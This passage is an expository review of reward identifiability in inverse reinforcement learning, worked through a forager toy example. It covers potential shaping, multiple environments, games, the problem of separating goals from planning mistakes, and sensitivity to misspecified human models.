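Behaviour also carries no information about rewards in places the agent can't reach. If a forager can't cross the river to a cave, it makes the same choices whether the cave holds food or a trap. A softmax agent tries every action sooner or later, so this gap covers only unreachable places. A perfect planner also avoids many places it could reach, and the rewards there could have almost any values too low to draw it in. In a simulation, the experimenter can start the agent in the cave, as with the fox's den.

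### Potential shaping

Another ambiguity remains even if the agent visits every state. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s. It then changes the reward for taking action a in state s and landing in state s′ to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, written β earlier. The agent gets a bonus for entering a state and pays it back on leaving. The potential has to be zero wherever a trial ends, since the agent never leaves.

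If Φ(B) = 2 and Φ = 0 everywhere else, going from A to B pays 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 instead of 0, and going from B to the food pays 2 − 2 = 0 instead of 2. Going to C still pays 1. At A, the option of going to B is worth 1.8 under both reward functions, so the forager still picks it 69% of the time. The original function rewards the forager for reaching the food behind B, while the new one rewards it for reaching B and gives it nothing for the food.

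To see why the extra terms never affect behaviour, add them up along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The bonus γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the same happens at every later step. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. It lowers the value of every option there by the same amount, so a perfect planner ranks them as before. A softmax agent's probabilities don't change either, because subtracting Φ from every value multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, e^(−Φ). Kang proves the same result for the soft Bellman equation, where lowering all the values in a state by Φ lowers the logarithm of their summed exponentials by Φ, so the terms cancel there too.

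Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. For a softmax agent whose rewards depend on the state and the action, shaping is essentially the only ambiguity. Two reward functions produce the same soft policy in a given environment if and only if they differ by a potential-shaping term, averaged over the states the action might lead to. The economists Magnac and Thesmar established this for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch established it for IRL in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). In 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended the identifiability results from finite sets of states and actions to general sets, such as the positions on a continuous map.

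Cao and colleagues explain the size of the family by counting. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities. That leaves n free numbers, one potential for each state. The forager has three rewards (A to B, A to C, and B onwards) and one independent probability, which leaves two free numbers, the potentials of A and B.

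They also give a recipe for producing every member of the family. Choose any value function v whatsoever. With a sensitivity of 1, the reward function

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

leads to the observed policy π, and its value function is v. Three choices of v give these rewards for the forager:

| Move | v(A) = 2.17, v(B) = 2 | v(A) = 2.17, v(B) = 0 | v = 0 everywhere |
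|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 1.8 | −0.37 |
| A to C | 1 | 1 | −1.17 |
| B onwards | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of picking B | 69% | 69% | 69% |

The first column shows the true reward function, and the second shows one that rewards the agent for its location. In the third, each reward is the logarithm of the action's probability. This third reward function fits the behaviour perfectly, but it only restates the policy.

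Adding the same constant to every reward is shaping with the same potential in every state, so it doesn't affect the behaviour of an agent that acts forever. The forager's trials end, though, and going through B takes two moves while going through C takes one, so the constant favours B. An extra reward of 1 per move would raise B's advantage from 0.8 to 1.7, and the forager would pick B 85% of the time.

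### Food or place

Suppose someone empties the patch behind B, and the forager learns of it. Under the true reward function, B is now worth 0 and C is worth 1, so the forager picks B only 27% of the time. But suppose the observer had chosen the reward function that attaches reward to the place. The move from B to an empty patch never occurred in the data, so the observer assumes that move has a reward of 0. B is still worth 1.8 under this function, and the observer wrongly predicts that the forager will pick it 69% of the time. An assistant that relied on this reward function would keep leading the forager to an empty patch.

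The shaping formula gives the unseen move a reward of 0 − 2 = −2. B is then worth 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0, and the prediction is right again, as Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem requires. The error comes from assigning a default reward of zero to a move missing from the data. That default is right if the forager wants food, but not if the fitted reward function has already rewarded it for arriving at B.

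Chance events create a similar problem without any unseen moves. Suppose the patch behind B has berries half the time and is bare otherwise. The forager's choice at A depends only on the average reward, which is 2. The reward could be 4 for berries and 0 for a bare patch, 2 for each, or 0 for berries and 4 for a bare patch. If the berries die out, B is worth 0, 1.8 or 3.6, depending on which of these the observer picked.

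Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the transition probabilities change for some state-action pairs, then for any numbers assigned to those pairs, there is a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly and has those numbers as its average rewards in the new environment. Even a small change in the dynamics can therefore remove the guarantee that an inferred reward function will transfer. The result assumes that rewards can vary with the next state.

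### Restricting the reward function

We can shrink the family of possible reward functions by assuming that rewards depend only on the state, not on how the agent got there or what it does there. This isn't always enough to identify a single function. Both of the forager's candidate reward functions can fit the assumption, since one rewards being at the food and the other rewards being at B.

Cao and colleagues give the exact condition for environments in which each action in a given state always has the same result. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either one in a single step from the same state. The data identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to a constant, if and only if chains of links connect all the states. B and C are linked because the forager can reach both from A. The food patch is not linked to either, because the forager can reach it only from B, where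 it has no other option.

An experimenter could test whether the forager wants the food or the place by adding a shortcut from A straight to the food, which is easy to do in a simulated world. If the forager wants the food, the shortcut is worth 2, and it takes the shortcut 2.7 times as often as it goes to C. If it wants the place, the shortcut is worth 0, and it goes to C 2.7 times as often as it takes the shortcut.

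A simulator can't force an agent's rewards to depend only on states, but the agent's observed behaviour can show that they don't. A state-only reward function has far fewer free parameters than a policy, so most policies don't fit any such function. For example, if a cyclist dislikes turning left, wherever the turn leads, her choices at junctions may not fit any set of rewards for the junctions alone.

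Adversarial IRL relies on this assumption. Its classifier contains one term for the reward and another for the potential, which training is meant to separate. Kang shows that the reward term is guaranteed to hold the true reward only if the reward depends on the state alone, every action has a deterministic result, the links cover all the states, and training reaches its exact solution.

Instead, economists usually fix the reward of one action, called the anchor, in every state. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine, at a cost the model took as given. Once the anchor's reward is known in every state, the policy determines all the other rewards. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that doesn't limit which preferences the model can express. However, the forager's only action at B is to move on, so that has to be the anchor there. An economist who sets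 its reward to 0 assumes that the forager wants the place, and will mispredict what happens when the patch is empty.

### Changing the environment

The ambiguity arises because a policy depends on both the reward for an action and the value of the state it leads to. An observer can separate the two by also watching the agent act with the same rewards in an environment where its actions lead to different states. Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments are enough to identify a state-action reward up to a constant.

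Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a computable test for whether two environments differ sufficiently to identify the reward. With n states, each environment has one unknown value per state, so two environments have 2n unknowns. The recipe above must give the same reward in both, which supplies one equation for every state and action. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if 2n − 1 of these equations are independent.

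A trial with 18 states and 5 actions gave 90 equations for 36 unknowns, and all 100 randomly generated cases had the required 35 independent equations. On a simulated grid of 100 squares, changing the share of an agent's moves that went astray from 20% to 40% was enough to recover the true reward up to a constant.

Changing the discount factor can also distinguish these objectives. With a discount factor of 0.5, food behind B is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as C, so a forager whose objective is food would pick B half the time. A forager whose objective is the place would still pick B 69% of the time. Shaping terms built for a discount factor of 0.9 no longer cancel at 0.5.

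Few agents have a discount factor that an experimenter can set directly. A planning program may have one, but a trained network would need retraining, and nobody knows of an equivalent setting in the brain. The experimenter can get a similar effect by ending some trials at B. If four out of nine trials end there, the food is again worth 0.9 × 5/9 × 2 = 1.

A deadline can also show which objective an agent has. Cao and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the environment, a reward that doesn't change over time can be identified from how the policy changes as a known deadline approaches. With one move left, a forager that wants food has no reason to go to B and picks it 27% of the time, while one that wants to be at B still picks it 69% of the time.

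The discount factors help only if the observer knows them. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, studied agents that share a reward function but have different discount factors, and found that more reward functions fit when those factors are unknown. If one forager picks B 69% of the time and another 50%, the payoff behind B could be 2, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, or 3, with discount factors of 0.6 and 0.33. The paper's two algorithms learn a shared reward function and a discount factor for each agent that together reproduce all the agents' policies.

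When the environments are too similar, the estimate is very sensitive to error. With 1,000 trials at each of the discount factors 0.9 and 0.5, the standard error on the payoff of 2 behind B is about 0.23. With 0.9 and 0.85, it is about 1.9, so the estimate is almost useless. A simulator helps because the experimenter can make the environments as different as the agent can handle.

There are two further requirements. First, the reward for an action in a given state must not depend on where the action leads. If it can depend on that, a fully shaped reward function predicts correctly under any dynamics, so changing only the dynamics can't rule it out. Second, the agent must adapt to each environment. If an experimenter empties the patch but restores the forager to its old saved state before every trial, the forager never learns of the change and keeps picking B 69% of the time, just as if it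 wanted the place. The experimenter has to let the forager learn the new layout first and restore it to a state saved after that.

These theorems describe several agents with the same reward function. Two people rarely share a reward function, but copies of a simulated agent do, at least at first. Observing the copies in different environments can resolve the ambiguity about their reward function, while observing them in the same environment only adds more of the same data. Rolland and colleagues note that a single agent would also be enough if its environment changes over time and it adapts.

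### What no number of environments can reveal

Rolland and colleagues proved that an observer can never fully identify the reward, however many environments they try, if the state includes something that changes independently of the agent's actions, such as the weather. If nothing the forager does can bring sunshine or take it somewhere sunny, its choices don't depend on how much it likes sunshine. In a simulation, an experimenter could get round this by giving the forager a lever that changes the weather, because its use of the lever would reflect how much it likes sunshine.

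A reward function can give the best policy in a new environment even if it has been only partly identified. Rolland and colleagues proved that all the reward functions that fit the behaviour observed so far will do this if and only if observing an agent in the new environment would not rule any of them out. They tested this on a grid where wind pushed the agent off course. No number of agents was enough to recover the true reward. But after four agents, each with different odds for the wind's direction, more agents added no information, and the fitted reward gave the best policy under new odds.

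They found the same in a model of a firm that invests under random shocks to its productivity. Two environments gave 552 independent equations, fewer than the 799 required, but the fitted reward still predicted the firm's behaviour in a third environment with shocks at least 15 times as large. When the researchers assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, existing capital and new investment), they could recover it exactly.

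Asking questions can provide information that watching can't. Skalse and colleagues analysed data in which someone repeatedly judges which of two stretches of behaviour is better. If the stretches can be as short as a single move, and the answers follow a softmax, the comparisons determine the reward of every possible move. For example, a simulated person who compared arriving at B with eating the food behind it would directly show which one they value more. If the person compares only complete trials, most of the shaping ambiguity remains. Perfectly consistent answers are less informative than noisy ones because they give only the order of the rewards, not their sizes. These results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise, and real people's errors may not follow a softmax.

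### Agents that respond to each other

In a game, each player's environment includes the other players, so when one player changes policy, the environment changes for the others. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it by softmax. In one example, a ranger wants to learn a poacher's objectives to plan patrols.

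Suppose the ranger patrols on half of all nights, and the poacher knows how often but not when. Staying at home is worth 0 to the poacher. One poacher gains 3 on an unguarded night and loses 1 on a guarded one, an average gain of 1. Another gains 1 either way because patrols don't bother him. With a sensitivity of 1, both go out on 73% of nights, so the ranger can't tell them apart at this level of patrols, however long the ranger watches. If the ranger patrolled every night, the first would go out on only 27% of nights and the second still on 73%. The ranger therefore needs to know which poacher it is, and can find out by changing the patrols.

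Bergerault and colleagues proved that in some games no single fixed policy for the leader is informative enough. Learning from one can leave the leader with a strategy that falls short of the best by an amount that doesn't shrink, however many observations it makes. Their algorithm instead chooses the leader's policies based on how much the follower's responses will reveal. The shortfall then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. The researchers also proved that no method can do substantially better in the hardest games. The algorithm aims to learn a reward function that is good enough for choosing the leader's strategy, rather than the follower's exact one.

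For games that unfold over many states, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives rank conditions, similar to Rolland and colleagues' test, under which the players' behaviour identifies the reward. Where the conditions fail, its algorithm estimates the whole set of reward functions that fit the behaviour. With simulated players, an experimenter can control the ranger, try patrol schedules that would be too expensive or dangerous in a real reserve, and record how the same poacher responds to each.

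## Can an agent's goals be separated from its mistakes?

A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline and expects to need two weeks. She stays up late writing and still misses the deadline. Most people would conclude that she wanted to finish on time and misjudged the work. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show how much the inferred goal depends on what the observer assumes about her planning. If the observer assumes that she plans well apart from random slips, her behaviour can't show whether she underestimated the work, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. If the observer assumes that she overvalues the near future, the observer may infer a reward function that includes a love of writing late at night. An assistant with that reward function might delete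 her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

The identifiability results described so far assume that the observer knows the planner. If the observer must also infer the planner, the range of possible goals is much wider.

### One behaviour, many planners

In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong formalized this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. In their notation, a planner p turns a reward function R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. An observer who knows the policy perfectly still has to split it into p and R. Any reward function will fit, because there is always a planner that ignores it and returns π.

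Suppose a forager goes to C every time and eats the food there, which is worth 1, although food worth 2 lies behind B. In fact it wants food, but wrongly believes that the patch behind B is empty. At least five planner-reward pairs produce this behaviour:

| Planner | Reward function | How an assistant would help |
|---|---|---|
| Plans well, but believes the patch behind B is empty | Food is good | Show it the food behind B |
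| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever it does, 0 for anything else | Leave it alone |
| Follows a fixed habit, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | Do anything, since nothing matters |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever it does, 0 for anything else | Stop it from doing what it does |
| Believes the patch is empty and picks the worst option | Food is bad | Keep it away from food |

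*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* uses the reward function that gives 1 for whatever the agent does to show that any policy maximises some utility function. We therefore learn nothing about an agent from the fact that it can be described as a maximiser.

Watching an agent in several environments doesn't necessarily separate its goals from its mistakes, although it can often resolve the ambiguity due to potential shaping. If the forager behaves differently in a new forest, an observer can extend the fixed habit to include that behaviour and still assume the reward function is zero.

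Mindermann and Armstrong use a theorem of Everitt and colleagues to show how much an assistant could lose through this ignorance. For any policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function under which that policy loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose. Suppose an assistant has to pick B or C for the forager, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1. Picking the wrong one could lose 2. Tossing a coin limits the average loss to 1, and no other rule has a lower worst case.

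The paper relates this to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. Here, the extra premise is an assumption about the planner.

### Does the simplest explanation win?

Scientists also have many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong mainly argue that this rule doesn't solve the problem of inferring goals. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity).

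Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a billion bits long, and that simple conversions take 100 bits. Running the planner on the reward function converts any pair that fits the policy into a program for that policy. No such pair can be more than 100 bits shorter than the shortest program, because converting it would then produce an even shorter one. Adding "always do this" and a reward of zero turns the shortest program into a fixed-habit pair that is at most 100 bits longer, and so within 200 bits of the shortest pair that fits. The same reasoning applies to the agent that wants exactly what it does and the one that wants the opposite.

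A sensible pair of planner and reward function also has a reversed version of almost the same length, made by putting one minus sign in front of the reward function and another inside the planner. An observer who relied on length alone could conclude that a person hates everything they appear to like and consistently fails to avoid it.

The argument also needs the intended pair, the one most people would consider right, to be longer than these. Mindermann and Armstrong argue for this informally and call it a conjecture, mainly because the intended pair contains a lot of information about mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair has to specify how much of each price reflects the person's taste and how much reflects the irrelevant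 number. With the fixed habit, the person never makes a mistake, which takes almost no space to write down.

They also argue that the line between goals and mistakes depends partly on who draws it. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. If the line does depend partly on who draws it, a person's behaviour doesn't contain all the information needed to draw it.

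In the NIPS reviews (2018) of the paper, one reviewer objected that the draft assumed, without justification, that the intended pair was complex, but raised the score after reading the authors' explanation. Another complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without an experiment involving a human.

A critic of the published version found a related gap. The intended pair could be very long and still be the shortest way to produce the policy. For a forager in a large forest, a table of moves might have a million entries, while a map of the food and a planning routine might fit on a page. The shortest program for the forager's policy would then consist of the map and the routine. A fixed-habit pair would have to contain both to be almost as short, and a search that started with the shortest pairs would find the intended one first.

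The critic added that the argument would also count against using Occam's razor in physics. Physicists explain events with laws and starting conditions. One could always replace the laws with a list of everything that happened, but most people don't conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

Armstrong replied that physicists are trying to predict events, and that simplicity helps to predict human behaviour too, but splitting the behaviour into goals and mistakes is a separate step. The intended pair of planner and reward function has to produce a map of the person's mistakes as well as the policy, so it must be longer than the policy unless there is a short way to compute the map from the policy, which nobody has found. The critic answered that this argument assumes its conclusion, because if applying the planner to the reward function is the shortest way to produce the behaviour,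 the policy's shortest program already contains both.

Neither side has a proof. The critic is right that being almost as short as the intended pair is not enough to make a bad pair more probable. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so a pair that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely. A bad pair could therefore be within 200 bits of the intended pair and still be far less probable. The reversed twin is harder to dismiss, because a routine that finds the lowest total is about as short as one that finds the highest. Which of the two is shorter may depend on details of the programming language.

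People do sometimes use simplicity to judge motives. Suppose a man says he wants to help the poor, but he gives little, gives it where others can see, and never checks whether it does any good. One could say he cares about the poor and add a separate excuse for each fact, but it is simpler to say he wants others to think he cares. Even the critic, however, suspected that Occam's razor would not be enough. The shortest description of a person may have many parts that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. Someone would then have to decide which parts an AI system should serve and which it should try to improve on.

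### What the agent's internals can settle

An experimenter can also read the program that produces a simulated agent's behaviour. Armstrong has argued that even complete knowledge of the program isn't enough to separate the agent's goals from its mistakes, because a program has no labels identifying the agent's beliefs and preferences.

Suppose the forager's program contains two tables of numbers, X and Y, and a routine that combines them to choose a move. An experimenter might call X its beliefs and Y its preferences, but the program would run the same way if the labels were swapped. The experimenter could also call the whole program the planner and say there are no preferences, which again treats the forager as following a fixed habit. That labelling is simpler than the natural one because it doesn't have to specify where one part ends and another begins.

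A perfect brain emulation would let researchers predict everything a person would do and trace every signal behind it, but no part of it would be marked as a preference. There might be no such part, because a preference could be a quantity that an observer calculates from many parts of the brain but that the brain itself never calculates.

One objection is that people know what they want, so the information must be somewhere in their brains. Armstrong accepts that people can interpret themselves and each other, and attributes this to their theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone thinks and wants. An AI system could use that ability if researchers wrote it out explicitly or showed the system where in the brain to find it. Either approach would require information beyond the raw workings of the brain.

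Still, reading the program can rule out many explanations once the experimenter has some idea of what a belief or a preference is. For example, beliefs should change quickly in response to new observations, and preferences should change slowly. If X changes whenever the forager looks behind a bush and Y stays the same for weeks, X is more likely than Y to represent its beliefs. The experimenter could then change the entry in X for the patch behind B from "empty" to "full". If the forager starts going to B, a false belief explains its earlier trips to C better than a dislike of B does.

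The experimenter supplies the assumptions about beliefs and preferences, and it is unclear how many a human brain would require. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, an algorithm needs only a few assumptions to sort the brain into sensible parts. In his pessimistic scenario, beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that the algorithm can't separate them even with many examples. Armstrong expects knowledge of the brain, such as the location of a pleasure centre, to reduce how many assumptions are needed.

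### Why people agree about each other's goals

Even if goals can't be inferred from behaviour alone, people infer them all the time and often reach the same conclusions. Mindermann and Armstrong attribute this to shared "normative assumptions" that people did not learn from observation. One is that people are usually reasonably good at getting what they want. Others might be that a red face and shouting are signs of anger, or that a sudden change in someone's values tends to come with a personal crisis.

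Armstrong illustrates what could happen without these shared assumptions by imagining an alien who studies humans. Members of her species are sincere when they speak in public with strong emotion, so she assumes humans are too. She notices that people praise the powerful in public, mock them in private and then obey them, which seems to support her view. If someone takes her aside and quietly explains that she has it backwards, she discounts the explanation because it was calm and private. She could learn to predict what people do very well and still be wrong about what they want.

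Some readers of this story disagreed that calm, private speech is more sincere, pointing out that people also use strong emotion to express things they would normally hold back. People evidently agree on the easy cases but disagree on some of the others.

Because people agree on easy cases, they can supply the missing assumptions, for instance by labelling examples of behaviour as mistakes. These shared assumptions could be wrong about a particular person, but they are a reasonable place to start if the aim is to build AI systems that people would consider helpful.

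Armstrong's later research agenda looks for preferences in the mental models people use when they think. According to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, it starts with partial preferences, which are simple judgements that A is better than B, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. It would then sort these by level, placing preferences about one's own preferences above ordinary ones, and combine them from the top down into a single utility function.

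### Scoring goals by how well the agent pursues them

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a mathematical way to choose between goals. It scores each candidate utility function, a numerical measure of how good an outcome is, by how well the agent's program pursues it. The first part of the score is

g = −log₂ (share of random policies that do at least as well as the agent's)

If only one random policy in 1,024 does as well as the agent, g is 10 bits. The total score is g minus K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the utility function. Subtracting K prevents the proposal from crediting a table with the goal of being exactly the table it is, since describing that goal would take a very long program.

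Suppose a forager makes 1,000 choices between two paths, one of which leads to food each time. On 900 occasions, it takes the path to the food. On the other 100, the food is behind red leaves, which it wrongly believes to be poisonous, and it takes the other path. With invented but plausible program lengths, the scores are:

| Utility function | g | K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get food | 535 | 50 | 485 |
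| Get food, except behind red leaves | 1,000 | 60 | 940 |
| Do exactly what this forager's program does | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| Avoid food | 0 | 51 | −51 |
| Nothing matters | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The proposal easily rejects the reversed goal and the absence of any goal because it assumes that an agent is better than chance at getting what it wants. This is the kind of normative assumption that Mindermann and Armstrong said was necessary. But the proposal also rejects "get food", because the forager's false belief affects its choices consistently. In this simple form of the score, describing the mistake as a preference takes only ten bits and improves g by 465 bits.

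The goal of doing exactly what the program does also beats "get food". A commenter on the proposal argued that if random policies are equally likely to take any sequence of actions, an agent that has made more choices than there are bits in its program could appear to want only to act like itself. The result therefore depends on how the random policies are chosen, and the commenter asked what Kosoy intended.

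The score is part of a plan for an AI system that would find its user and help them. The system would look for agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently, then narrow the list to its likely user. It would serve the user's goals as they were before it started running, so it would gain nothing by changing what the user wants. Kosoy first called the plan PreDCA and later renamed it Physicalist Superimitation. Her 2023 overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, describes it as a "hypothesized alignment protocol". The mathematics is unfinished, and a later update to the agenda reported still more open problems ready to work on than researchers to work on them.

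### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

A false belief can look like an odd preference. Suppose a forager chooses by softmax with a sensitivity of 1 and thinks there is only a 50% chance of food behind B, when food is always there. It values that food at 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, it estimates that going to B is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9, compared with 1 for C, so it picks B 47.5% of the time. An observer who assumes that the forager knows about the food will infer that it values the food at 1 instead of 2.

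If the observer treats both the belief and the value as unknown, it can infer only their product. The choices fit a 50% chance of food worth 2, certainty of food worth 1, or a 25% chance of food worth 4. The observer can separate belief from value by letting the forager see the food and then testing the forager again. If the forager now picks B 69% of the time, the food is worth 2 to it, so it must previously have thought the chance of finding food was 50%.

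Mistakes in planning can also look like preferences. Shah and colleagues simulated several kinds of agent on a grid with rewards and dangers, where moves sometimes go astray:

- An overconfident agent takes the shortest route along the edge of a dangerous area because it underestimates the chance of slipping in. It seems not to mind the danger.
- An underconfident agent takes a long detour to avoid the same danger, and seems to dread it.
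- A short-sighted agent goes to a small reward nearby because it never looks far enough to see the large one. It seems to like the small reward more.
- An agent that overvalues immediate rewards, and knows it, takes a longer and riskier route to avoid passing the small reward and giving in. It seems to dislike the small reward.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to deal with agents that make mistakes. Researchers can add known biases to the planner by hand or learn the planner from data. Evans and colleagues did the first, using a Bayesian method that infers an agent's preferences together with its short-sightedness and its tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. Reddy and colleagues fitted a model of people's beliefs about how their actions affect the world. This made the inferred rewards more accurate, according to Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's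 *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022).

An agent's mistakes can reveal more about its goals than perfect planning would, if the observer knows the agent's bias. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, gives an example in which an agent stands near a hole, with one reward above the hole and another below. A rational agent moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so its behaviour doesn't show which one it prefers. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

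Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This doesn't rule out the possibility that the person has the opposite rewards and plans to minimize them, so they added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the observer knows the person's rewards in some tasks, learns the planner from those tasks and then uses it to infer the rewards in others. In the other, the observer assumes that the person is close to optimal and learns the planner and the rewards together.

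Shah and colleagues represented the planner with a neural network built to imitate step-by-step planning, and tested both versions on simulated agents with biases. Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the resulting errors were much larger than the benefit, even when the observer knew some of the rewards. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems would need to combine learning from data with existing knowledge of human biases.

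### How much does a slightly wrong model matter?

No model of human planning will ever be exactly right, so the usefulness of IRL for learning what people want depends on whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward function. Hong and colleagues found both discouraging and encouraging answers to this question.

The answer is discouraging for tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how far to turn a steering wheel. A theorem shows that for any set of recorded actions and any assumed model of the demonstrator, there is a possible true demonstrator who behaves almost identically to the model in every state, but whose reward function the observer gets badly wrong, with a squared error in the reward parameters of more than half the largest possible. This holds however close the model is to the demonstrator, and even if every recorded action is the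 one the demonstrator was most likely to take.

The construction makes the demonstrator deviate slightly from the observer's model, near the recorded data. In one example, an agent picks a number from 0 to 1, and a parameter θ determines whether it prefers low or high numbers. The true demonstrator behaves as the model predicts, except that when θ is almost 0, it is a billion times more likely than predicted to pick a number within a window around the recorded one. This window can be so narrow that the overall behaviour hardly changes. But if the recorded number is high, the observer infers a preference for high numbers, when the true explanation is that the demonstrator prefers low ones and has this quirk. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, since the quirk has to match the recorded data.

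The encouraging answer is an upper limit on the average error:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

Here the model's error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. Halving this error halves the limit. The result requires that only one set of parameters fits the data best, and that the policies satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity, whose strength is the number c. Roughly, this means that once increasing a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, increasing it further can't make the action more attractive again. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should not make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

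They also calculated how far particular biases can push the model's error. If the observer assumes the wrong discount factor, the model's error is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (difference in discount factors) / ((1 − β₁)(1 − β₂))

where β₁ and β₂ are the true and assumed discount factors. This limit can be very loose. With two actions, a largest reward of 2, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.85, it is about 27. The forager's actual choices at A under these two discount factors differ by only about 0.001 on the same measure.

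In experiments, more accurate models of the demonstrator consistently led to more accurate inferred rewards. Hong and colleagues used three grids where the agent chose between a nearby reward of 1 and a more distant goal of unknown value, with lava to avoid and a 30% chance that each move would go astray. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated that chance or were short-sighted. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the model. The same happened in three versions of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, with demonstrators that misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning the game.

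The researchers then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. As the researchers blended more of the imitation into the observer's model of the player, the error in the inferred landing spot shrank, and there was no sign that a small error in the model could cause a very large error in the inferred spot. This was a favourable test because blending moves the model straight towards the right answer, which correcting a model of people one bias at a time is not guaranteed to do.

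Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They objected to measuring error by the distance between reward parameters, because two reward functions whose values are all close to zero can be near each other and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Their measure instead compares how reward functions rank policies. It runs from 0, for identical rankings, to 1, and 0.5 is already very large.

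They proved that, on this measure, no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the rewards, such as the softmax or maximum-entropy model, can guarantee a small error, however close the model is to the truth. For example, the forager picks B 50.25% of the time if B is worth 0.01 more to it than C, and 49.75% of the time if B is worth 0.01 less. A model that is wrong by half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. The forager would lose very little from this mistake, but the measure ignores the overall size of the rewards and counts it as a complete reversal.

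Skalse and Abate also proved that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. This happens because potential shaping cancels exactly only at the discount factor it was designed for. Suppose an observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the true one is 0.89. The inferred reward function could include an extra 900 for the forager when it arrives at B and a penalty of 1,000 when it leaves. At 0.9 these cancel, since 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so the observer's data can't rule them out. At 0.89, they add 900 − 890 = 10 to the value of B, far more than any of the food is worth. The same can happen if the observer is slightly wrong about where actions lead. But a wrong assumption about the agent's sensitivity doesn't change the ranking, because it only multiplies all the rewards by the same number.

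The two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues proved a limit on the average error for well-behaved models with a single best-fitting reward function. Skalse and Abate required a guarantee for every possible reward function, including ones with huge bonuses that cancel out. A method that favours small rewards would be unlikely to select those functions. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid some of their results, but point out that the restricted set must still contain the true reward function.

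Simulating a person would remove the experimenter's errors about where actions lead, but the experimenter would still have to guess the person's discount factor and beliefs. Skalse and Abate recommend caution when using IRL to infer human preferences, including checking the inferred reward functions carefully and combining behavioural data with other kinds of data.

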